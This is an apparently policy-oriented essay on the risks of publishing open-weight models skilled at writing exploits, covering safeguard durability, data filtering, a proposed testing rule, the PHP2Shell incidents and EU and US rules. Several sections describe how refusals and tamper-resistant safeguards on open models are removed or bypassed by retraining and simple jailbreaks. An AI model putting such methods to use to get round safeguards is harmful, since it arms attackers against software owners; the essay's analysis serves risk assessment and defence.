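If each release is compared only with the one before, many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody examined. Suppose a government allowed any open model that scored no more than 10 points above the best one already public. Starting from GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench, four successive releases that each gained 8 points would reach 56%, slightly above GLM-5.3's score. The rule would allow all four without anyone having to decide whether 56% was acceptable.

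A developer can fairly reply that it controls only its own release. If the first three models are already public, withholding the fourth prevents only the harm from the last 8 points. But every developer in the series can say the same, and each release raises the baseline for the next. Commey makes the related point that a release can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while increasing the total amount of dangerous capability in circulation.

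Successive models add to the risk when they give attackers new skills or bring in new attackers. Otherwise they add little, since a gang with twenty equally good models is hardly more dangerous than a gang with one. A test of skill alone could miss the new attackers. For example, a model that matched GLM-5.2 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price wouldn't raise the best public score, but it would cut the cost of a long attack run from $46 to about a dollar.

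Defences may also improve between releases. Kapoor and colleagues include this in their fifth step, and a comparison with 2024 would ignore every flaw fixed since then. Against exploit-writing, however, defences improve only as fast as owners install the fixes. Z.ai's score more than doubled in the ten weeks between the releases of the GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 weights, while 12% of KEV cases in Qualys' data were still open after 90 days.

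One remedy is to set an absolute limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Commey describes it, requires stronger tests and protections once a model crosses a defined level of capability. Such a limit catches gradual increases in capability, but it can also block a release that would give attackers almost nothing new because rivals have published equally capable models. Commey objects that two equally capable models may need different treatment if attackers have substitutes for only one of them.

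A reviewer could instead compare the new model with both the best open model available today and the best one available on a fixed earlier date, such as January 1, 2026. If the first difference is small and the second is large, withholding this model may achieve little, but the government has a reason to pay for faster patching or seek limits that apply to several developers. The tests have to stay the same over time. In July, AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. Someone other than the developer should choose the earlier date, because a developer that wants to publish its model would benefit from picking a recent one.

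## Whether safeguards survive modification

Comparisons between a new model and its substitutes usually cover the versions their developers released. But anyone who downloads the weights can modify them, and attackers will use a modified version if it helps them more. Safeguards on a model with published weights therefore have to withstand people who can work on removing them in private, for as long as they like, without risking an account ban.

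A safeguard on published weights also has to last much longer than one on a hosted model. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that somebody publishes a cheap way around the safeguard. If the developer of a hosted model takes 19 days to fix it, about as long as Fable 5 was offline in the summer, the safeguard is broken for an average of six days a year. With published weights, the developer can't fix the copies people already have, so the chance that the safeguard has failed on all of them is 30% after one year and 66% after three.

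A safeguard only has to last until attackers can download a better model. In 2026 that could take a few months, since GLM-5.3 overtook GLM-5.2 after ten weeks. But if developers began withholding models that failed a durability test, the models that passed would remain among the best available for longer, so their safeguards would have to last longer.

### Refusals leave the skill in place

A model acquires most of its knowledge from text and code in the first and longest stage of training. Developers usually add refusals near the end, which changes how the model responds to a request but leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in the weights. A small amount of further training can therefore undo refusals that took a company months to design.

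Some models rarely refuse even before modification, so an attacker would not need to remove their safeguards. When British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to CAISI.

GLM-5.3 had more elaborate protections. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai designed them to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised testing. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past these protections 64% to 100% of the time with the simple techniques that failed against Claude.

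Even the 64% success rate understates the risk, because someone with a private copy can try again using only more computing time. Two independent tries would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and three would have a 95% chance. The model behind those safeguards nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and part of Claude's advantage comes from hosting, but neither point helps Z.ai much, because someone who holds the weights can modify the model as well as use the simple techniques. Anthropic's percentages are therefore a minimum for that attacker.

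### Training a model to resist modification

The best-known early attempt to make safeguards harder to undo is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024). During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model, then adjusted the weights so that the safeguard would still work afterward. They reported that their safeguards held through hundreds of retraining steps, each a small update to the weights.

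Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to an attack, even a different random starting point, could defeat a safeguard that had looked durable. They advised researchers to claim durability only against precisely described attackers. This weakness arises because developers train a model to withstand the attacks they think to simulate, but a real attacker can try something else.

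Attackers may not need to retrain the model, because a pretrained model already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge. Defences like these are built on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods that involve no retraining. Across three collections of harmful requests, they raised the success rate of attacks on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

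A safeguard still mostly works at the 16% end of that range but is almost gone at 96%. The requests covered harmful behaviour in general, and a model that agrees to answer them may still be poor at writing exploits. The results are therefore evidence about the safeguards, not about how dangerous the unprotected models would be.

Developers can't easily tell which defence to use, because researchers have proposed dozens but tested them against different attacks and measured success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It provides a common set of tests and reports results for nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences and some without. Shared tests make it harder to choose an attack that makes a defence look good, but nine known attacks can't represent the ones people will invent after a release.

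### Leaving the material out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never teaching the model that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with material about dangerous biology filtered out of the first stage of training and some without the filter. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining.

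The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences added at the end of training could withstand. Filtering did little harm to unrelated abilities. An attacker can quickly undo a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge, but has to supply missing knowledge piece by piece.

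O'Brien and colleagues also reported that a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone includes it in a request. Their models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out more of the missing material from the data that remains.

### What Moonshot's data removal achieved

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi blog describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account of the experiment. As the additional training went on, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

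Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose, with the usual defences against exploits switched on. An attacker working from a newly published fix is in a similar position.

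Constantin gives Moonshot's scores for two other models as well. All four match what a test with 21 tasks would produce:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The test could also have had 42 tasks, or another multiple of 21. But if it had 21, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the data removal, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the drop was real, the removal cancelled only 9.5 of the 57.2 points the model had gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth.

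Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from pushing the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It reported that K3.1 Pro remained behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months, and the removal took the model from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. The removal worked by that standard, which is again a comparison with existing models. But a score of 81% is high enough to be useful to many attackers, regardless of what DeepSeek has published.

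The experiment also gives a rough idea of how durable the removal is. Moonshot made the unfiltered version by training the same base model with the security material left in, so someone with comparable resources could presumably put the material back and reach about 90%. Moonshot did not measure how close a criminal gang could get with a much smaller budget, which is what a government deciding about the release would most need to know.

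Maier rightly calls the with-and-without comparison rare, since few developers have published measurements of how much a safeguard reduced their model's abilities. Without Moonshot's figures, outsiders might have assumed that removing the data had also removed the skill.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

Much dangerous biological knowledge consists of facts about particular organisms. A filter can detect many of the documents that contain them, and a model trained without those documents can't easily infer the facts.

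Writing exploits depends much more on general programming skill. To turn a flaw into an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow how a program uses memory, make a guess, run the program and revise the guess when it fails. A programmer does the same when fixing an ordinary bug. If a developer removed everything useful for exploits, few people would want the model for programming. Moonshot kept general coding tasks, and its model kept most of its hacking skill.

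Harmful training documents are also hard to separate from useful ones. A bug report and its discussion may teach a model how to attack a program, how to repair it and how to avoid repeating the mistake. Removing such documents makes the model worse at all three, so a filter strong enough to stop attackers would also hurt the volunteers who maintain the program.

Hacking is also unusually easy to practise, because a computer can check whether a program crashes and can test thousands of attempts in a day without supervision. Biological experiments need a laboratory and can take weeks. A developer that has filtered its training text may therefore see the skill return when the model is trained on programming tasks, as Moonshot found when general training made its model better at hacking.

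Attackers can also supply information that the model lacks. The public fix for an N-day shows where the flaw is. A model that knows nothing about Firefox's history can still work from the changed lines, much as the models in O'Brien's study could use biological facts provided in a request.

These are differences of degree, since practical biology also depends on general reasoning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by August 2025 the best models, including open ones, scored within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on a test of laboratory know-how. Filtering might therefore achieve less in a very large model than O'Brien's results with small ones suggest, though it still has a better chance of working for biology than for hacking.

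### Assuming that the safeguards fail

Before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would defeat their safeguards and measured how dangerous the models could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes two kinds of modification. One removed the model's refusals, and the other made it as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, using specialised training data, tools and several attempts at each answer.

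The team trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. The team then compared the modified models with three leading open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. The modified models did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger protections.

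The modified gpt-oss did about as well on biology as the best open models, or slightly better. Zhang reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on the test of laboratory know-how. OpenAI judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to its decision to release the model.

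This is a better basis for releasing weights than a high refusal rate, because it doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving. But OpenAI tested its own model, so the result is only as reliable as its team's attempt to make the model dangerous. Capture-the-flag challenges are also easier than attacking current software. And gpt-oss passed mainly because it wasn't very capable compared with hosted models. A model like GLM-5.3, which can already break into current versions of Firefox, would do badly on a comparable test even without modification.

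*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such retraining tests before release. It warns that developers who don't expect anyone to test for tampering have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has published a partly similar approach. When it assessed its Inkling models, it mainly asked whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company cautions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that showing that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is important but not enough. It would widen access in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports.

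### A requirement that someone could test

A usable durability rule has to put numbers on the attacker's budget and on what the attacker must still be unable to do.

Let C(b) be the best score on a test of exploit-writing that anyone can get from the weights after spending b dollars on modifying them. For a model that has the skill but usually refuses, C rises steeply after a small amount of spending. For a model that never learned the skill, it rises slowly. The requirement is

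C(B) + m < L

where B is the attacker's budget, L is the highest acceptable score and m is a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer can meet it with strong safeguards, with careful filtering, or with a model that is simply not very good at hacking.

The choice of budget B can decide the result. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test, and three months later Moonshot had trained a model from the same base to 90.5%. K3 might have passed with a small budget, but it would have failed with one like Moonshot's. Setting B that high has little point, because an organisation that can afford such training can probably develop or obtain a capable model anyway.

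B should be well above what a typical criminal can spend, because modified weights are as easy to copy as the originals. If removing a safeguard costs $100,000, a seller with 1,000 customers can recover the cost by charging each $100. B should therefore be based on the budget of the richest attacker likely to sell the modified weights or give them away.

The cost of modifying a model also falls over time. If the cost of a given modification halves every year, a safeguard that should still stop an attacker with $250,000 in two years has to stop one with $1 million today.

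Attackers are limited by more than money. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A requirement might specify an attacker with $1 million, ten weeks, five experienced machine-learning engineers and rented chips. Zhang wants developers to settle these details before testing, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could pick an attacker weak enough for the model to pass after seeing the results.

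Someone other than the developer should modify the model to test its safeguards. A developer has reasons to stop trying once its model passes, and may have trained the model against the same attacks it uses in the test. Competitors have an incentive to keep trying until the model fails. Government bodies such as CAISI and AISI are better placed, provided they can report before the release. CAISI did not do so with GLM-5.2.

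The tester should also be free to choose attacks without telling the developer in advance. The tests could include the simple methods that defeated the defences in Kuo's study, as well as retraining to add skills. Afterwards the tester would have to keep the modified model as secure as any other dangerous software, since it would be the kind of model the rule is meant to prevent.

The ceiling L should refer to something that matters outside the test, such as complete exploits against fully updated software. The tasks need to be private, recent and numerous enough. At the 95% confidence level, a modified model that fails all of 21 tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 13%, while the upper limit is 3% if it fails all of 100.

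The ceiling may change over time. If most organisations installed fixes within a day, the ability to exploit N-days would do less damage, and L could rise for that skill. Patching data could then influence what developers may publish without setting a release date. Thinking Machines makes the general point that a model held back now may become less risky as the world changes.

Suppose the ceiling is 30%, the model scores 12% as its developer would release it, and the best modified version scores 24%. The model passes if no margin is required, but fails with a margin of 10 points because 24 plus 10 is more than 30.

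Nobody knows how large the margin should be. The rise from below 10% to as much as 96% in Kuo's study suggests that a new kind of attack can defeat a safeguard completely, and a modest margin would not be enough against such an attack. A margin makes most sense for a model that passes because it lacks the skill, since people usually have to build skills up gradually. If a model has the skill and relies on a barrier, it is safer to assume that someone will eventually remove the barrier, so testers should measure C without it.

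Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring that model after release, but anyone who publishes a model's weights has to accept whatever doubt remains on the release date.

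*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. A developer whose model failed could still host it, give vetted organisations private copies, or publish a version that is worse at hacking while keeping the full version on its servers. Private copies would need strong security, since a single leak would have the same effect as publication.

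If the ceiling were set at complete exploits against current software, GLM-5.3 would fail even unmodified, and K3.1 Pro probably would too. The requirement would currently amount to a ban on open weights for models near the frontier in hacking. Most published models are far less capable and could pass, and developers could still publish a strong model if they found a way to build one that was weak at exploits.

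### What removable safeguards are worth

Developers can fairly reply that most people never modify a model. If a model refuses to help a teenager attack a school's website, the teenager may give up, even though an expert could have removed the safeguard. Default safeguards could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, particularly since opportunists matter so much in Commey's model of who gains from a release.

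Safeguards probably deter less opportunistic misuse as time passes, though nobody has measured the change. Commey's range for this deterrence may be reasonable for a model's first days but too high a few months later, once a teenager can buy access to a copy with the refusals removed.

Refusals mainly burden defenders. Defenders can remove them, as attackers can, but they take a greater risk in doing so. A hospital may reasonably prohibit modified models from unknown sources, since whoever removed the refusals could have changed something else. Its security team may have nobody who can remove them safely. During an incident, it may not have time to try, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help.

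How much refusals hinder defenders depends on what the model refuses. GLM-5.2 refuses plainly malicious requests but not exploit work in general. Refusals like these hardly affect a security team, which has no reason to ask for help robbing a named company. They also stop only the least careful attackers, since anyone can leave out the victim's name.

Refusing all exploit-writing would deter more beginners than narrow refusals do, but it would also block a maintainer who wants to check whether a bug needs an urgent fix. Attackers would look for a copy with the refusals removed, while many maintainers would go without the model's help. Narrow refusals are therefore the better choice for published weights, because they barely hinder defenders and may discourage some people from misuse. They shouldn't help a model pass a durability test, though, because a competent tester would remove them before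 measuring anything.

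## What happened after capable weights were published

Since April, people had been predicting what would happen if a model like Claude Mythos Preview spread. The months since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 25, 2026, are a partial test of those predictions.

### What people predicted

Lambert later collected some of the April warnings. When Anthropic announced Glasswing on April 7, it wrote that the fallout could be severe. Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software and that "it would be chaos". On April 10 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

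Lambert made the opposite prediction around the start of October. He wrote that if someone had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new level of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He added that people warning that open models would soon cripple computer infrastructure in unprecedented ways had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

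Over the next few weeks, so many critical vulnerabilities became public, including some in GitLab and PHP, that people began calling the month "Black October". On October 30 Lambert asked whether he had been wrong. He largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had calmly predicted a period of instability. He thought the reported strain on incident responders looked like "the system working".

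None of these predictions included a number, so they are hard to score. Lambert comes closest to a usable test by distinguishing between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure "actually going down".

The April warnings also concerned a different event, in which attackers got Mythos in April, before Glasswing's partners had fixed much. GLM-5.3 came out 140 days later and is weaker at complete attacks, so few attacks this autumn would not show that an April leak would have been harmless. Many attacks would be stronger evidence against Lambert, because the world had more time to prepare than in the case he called fine.

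### How researchers found PHP2Shell

The most alarming disclosure of October was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

One of the flaws was already partly known because an outside audit had pointed to it in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix because the options risked breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many add-ons maintained by other people. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work kept stalling.

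PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that checks open-source software, and the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP as part of it. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an engineer who worked on the fixes says Calif asked him for an urgent meeting and showed PHP's security team a working exploit. Greig dates Calif's report to August 11 and adds that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

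August 11 was two weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so PHP's developers were already preparing the most famous disclosure of Black October before the release. The case is better evidence that defenders benefit from early access to hosted models, and that AI-assisted searches now often find the same flaw, than it is of any effect of open weights.

The fix took 71 days. PHP's developers publish source code, which Debian, Red Hat and other distributors turn into the packages people install, so the distributors needed the fix in advance. The developers also worked with companies that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, to prepare rules that would protect unpatched sites.

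Secrecy failed in the last days before disclosure. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that somebody tried the exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers on October 17, four days before disclosure. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of it. On October 20, screenshots of an anonymous post spread online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake.

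The developers brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, published the fix more than six hours before the release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation justified publishing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thought those reports didn't withstand scrutiny. The PHP Foundation, which pays several of the developers, complained that attackers could study Chainguard's version while everyone else was still waiting.

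Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution on the day of the release, which cut off public access to services. Many servers had no easy fix. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 reported versions that the PHP project no longer supports. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

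### Few successful attacks

Attempts to use PHP2Shell began before the release and continued after it, but few are known to have worked. The first detailed evidence of success came from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 24 attackers ran 35 commands on three of these decoys, which were running the last version of PHP before the fix. Karimi warned that his set-up made the attack easier than it would be on many real servers. CISA added both PHP2Shell flaws to its KEV catalogue two days later.

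By October 29 the monitoring company GreyNoise had counted six successful uses, according to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. The most serious known case was a campaign that the Israeli security company Dream described in *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026). The attackers, whom Dream suspects were Chinese, went after one vendor's firewalls and narrowed down their targets in stages:

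| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found with a search engine for internet devices | about 19,000 |
| Answered with their software version | about 5,000 |
| In the chosen countries, with a suitable version | 240 |
| Taken over | 25 |

(Greig gives the last figure as 24.) The attackers had tailored their exploit to particular versions of the firewall software and combined it with a second flaw in Linux to gain full control. They then broke further into the network of an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream thinks they probably still have access.

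Ordinary websites fared much better. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no WordPress site had been compromised as of October 30, although the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million exposed systems. One explanation, which Tsai attributes to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that the exploit needs several requests to reach the same "slot" on a server. An attacker can arrange that on a quiet test machine, but on a busy site other visitors' requests interfere.

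A campaign from before GLM-5.3 did more damage with a more reliable exploit. In April, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described a server from which an attacker had scanned millions of targets for React2Shell, an already public flaw from 2025. The attacker broke into more than 900 of them, many times the few dozen successes known for PHP2Shell by the end of October, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming agent, to help run the operation. For mass attacks, a reliable exploit may matter more than the best available model.

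In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, news came of another flaw that reopened PHP2Shell's attack path (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Owners who had rushed to patch in October therefore had to patch again. On December 3, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

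### Attacks that used open models

Attackers use models with public weights. The clearest account comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which investigated an attacker who used Telegram to direct an AI agent running on DeepSeek. The attacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models. The agent looked for targets and their vulnerabilities, found exploit tools and launched attacks without human help. But the attacks that Unit 42 confirmed had done damage also involved manual work.

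The security company Hunt.io described a similar operation on September 3 in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). Its targets included the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. In July, Hunt.io had reported on an attacker who used Claude Code and DeepSeek together in four countries. Much of the campaign in the September report probably took place before GLM-5.3's weights were available, because Hunt.io delayed publication while it warned the relevant national authorities.

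These cases show that attackers find such models useful, but they provide little evidence of what publishing the weights contributed. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot also offer their models as hosted services, and an attacker who pays for one of those doesn't need a downloaded copy. To attribute an attack to the published weights, an investigator would have to show that the attacker ran a private copy or used a modified one that someone else was selling. The name "GLM" in an attacker's settings also does not prove that the attacker used GLM-5.3.

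The campaign Dream reported is even harder to interpret. The attackers had installed Claude Code and set up an attack tool to use DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream suspected from the style of about 40 scripts that AI had helped write them, but it had "no direct evidence" of this. Even if AI did help, the scripts could have come from Claude, one of the Chinese models, or a mixture.

Criminals were interested in open models before August. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many AI-written exploits used in real attacks were poor, and that most attackers lacked the skill to greatly expand their operations with AI. GLM-5.3 may have changed that by writing better exploits, though a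 gang would still have to build a working set-up around it, as Epoch AI did for Firefox.

### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Investigators can be wrong even about which flaw an attacker used. In October Unit 42 reported that attackers had broken into a European government agency through PHP2Shell and had apparently used an AI agent once inside. It later withdrew the claim about PHP2Shell. The agency had been running a vulnerable PHP application, but Unit 42 could not confirm that the attackers got in that way, according to an update to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Identifying the model an attacker used is usually harder, because a finished exploit may contain no trace of it. Cisco Talos found AI-generated playbooks and attack scripts in another series of break-ins, but investigators can seldom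 tell which model produced such text.

A privately run model also leaves no logs with a provider, as Saxe warned, so a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Suppose attackers had used private copies of GLM-5.3 in 100 successful break-ins, and investigators had a 2% chance of identifying the model in each. The chance that they would identify it in none is

0.98^100 = 0.13

With 20 break-ins, the chance of finding no confirmed cases would be 67%. If detection is this poor, finding none would make thousands of such break-ins very unlikely, but dozens would still be plausible.

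The surge of disclosures is ambiguous too. Each flaw that defenders find and fix adds to the count. Attackers can work from the published flaw until owners install the fix, which then leaves them with one less way in. Black October could be a sign of better defence, greater danger, or both, depending on how fast owners patch.

Harm could also come late, since VulnCheck's figures show that attackers often take more than a month to start using a flaw. Lambert wrote his reflection only 66 days after GLM-5.3's weights appeared. In Dream's campaign, the attackers only left themselves a way to return on 22 of the firewalls, so a count of damage in October would miss whatever they do with that access later.

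Finally, the emergency work may have prevented a disaster. Owners patched or closed their sites within hours, and Cloudflare and others had rules ready to block attacks. If that is why so few servers were compromised, the warnings were right. Alternatively, the exploit may not work on busy servers, in which case most sites were never in much danger. This second explanation fits the WordPress result somewhat better, because so many servers stayed unpatched. But filtering may have protected many of those too, and Wiz said that some of its partners had privately shown it exploits that worked on a variety of targets.

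### Data that would help

Each explanation predicts something that investigators could check.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Published weights caused extra attacks | After August 25, attacks rise most on flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit and older open models can't |
| Attackers relied on hosted models | Providers' logs show accounts building the exploits that later appear in attacks |
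| Defenders are finding more flaws | Disclosures rise while the share that attackers use falls |
| The harm is delayed | Access gained in the autumn leads to thefts or outages months later |
| Emergency work prevented harm | Attackers take over unprotected servers much more often than protected ones |

Testing the first row requires an experiment as well as a count. Researchers could give GLM-5.3 a sample of flaws published before and after August 25 and record which ones it can exploit. Suppose the share of flaws used by attackers rose from 2% before the release to 4% afterwards among those GLM-5.3 can exploit, and from 1% to 1.5% among the rest. The release might then account for the 1.5-percentage-point difference between the two increases. Some of that difference could still be due to hosted models, which improved over the same months and can exploit many of the same flaws. From November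 4, some could also be due to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Such a study would have to be large, because attackers exploit so few flaws. If they normally exploit 1% and the release doubled that, researchers would need about 2,300 flaws from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 could serve as a baseline, provided it counts later months the same way. Monthly figures would be more useful than a total for the second half of the year, which would mix nearly two months before the release with four months after it.

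Incident responders could collect more direct evidence by recording whether an attacker's machines hold model weights, which version, and whether someone has modified them. A copy of GLM-5.3 is large enough to be hard to overlook on a seized server. The files from the Addis Ababa attacks show that such evidence turns up. Careful attackers will leave less of it, so a count of these finds would give a minimum number of cases.

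## Whether release rules can bind every developer

A rule that makes developers delay releasing weights, or prove that their safeguards survive modification, protects people only if it binds the companies whose weights attackers would use. In 2026 the strongest open models for hacking came from China, while much of the debate about restricting them was in the United States. The EU, the US and China all have rules or guidance that affect open weights, but none sets a waiting period before release.

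### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, including as a download, wherever the company is based. Developers of open models are excused from some paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they lose that exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

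The threshold measures the size of the training run, so it can miss a model that is good at hacking. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use for each token, times the number of tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. An invented model that uses 40 billion of them and learns from 30 trillion tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24

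calculations, which is below the line. The Commission can still designate such a model if it matches the most advanced ones. If it does so after the weights are out, the new duties change nothing for people who already have a copy.

The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. Developers can comply with the Act in other ways if they can show that those are adequate. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a durability test than anything else in force. Developers who follow it should use safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as retraining, taking into account how they plan to release the model. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code doesn't specify the attacker's budget or the highest score a modified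 model may reach.

The code allows developers to delay release. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists phased access among the measures developers must consider, starting with registered users of a hosted service and widening after a period of monitoring. The code also makes a marginal comparison in its commitment to protect weights from theft, which does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. That is sensible for theft, since the thief would gain little, but it means a competitor's release can immediately end a company's duty to protect its weights.

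After a release, the Commission can demand information, get access to the model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But a recall could take down only the official download page. Incident reports are also less useful for open models, because a developer with no logs may learn of an attack from news reports.

Most people who modify a model fall outside the Act, because they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a model was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens and someone retrains it on 300 million, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The retraining uses about 0.003% of the original compute, or roughly 1/11,000 of the threshold. Someone who strips out a model's refusals and uploads the result is therefore very unlikely to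 take on those duties.

### The United States

American federal policy relies on encouragement and voluntary promises. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favours open models and leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer. The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies is voluntary. Neither can force a developer to test modified weights or wait before publishing them.

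The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, addresses the release of model weights in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The guidance is voluntary and advises developers to consider, before publishing weights, that other people can modify them and that the release is very hard to reverse.

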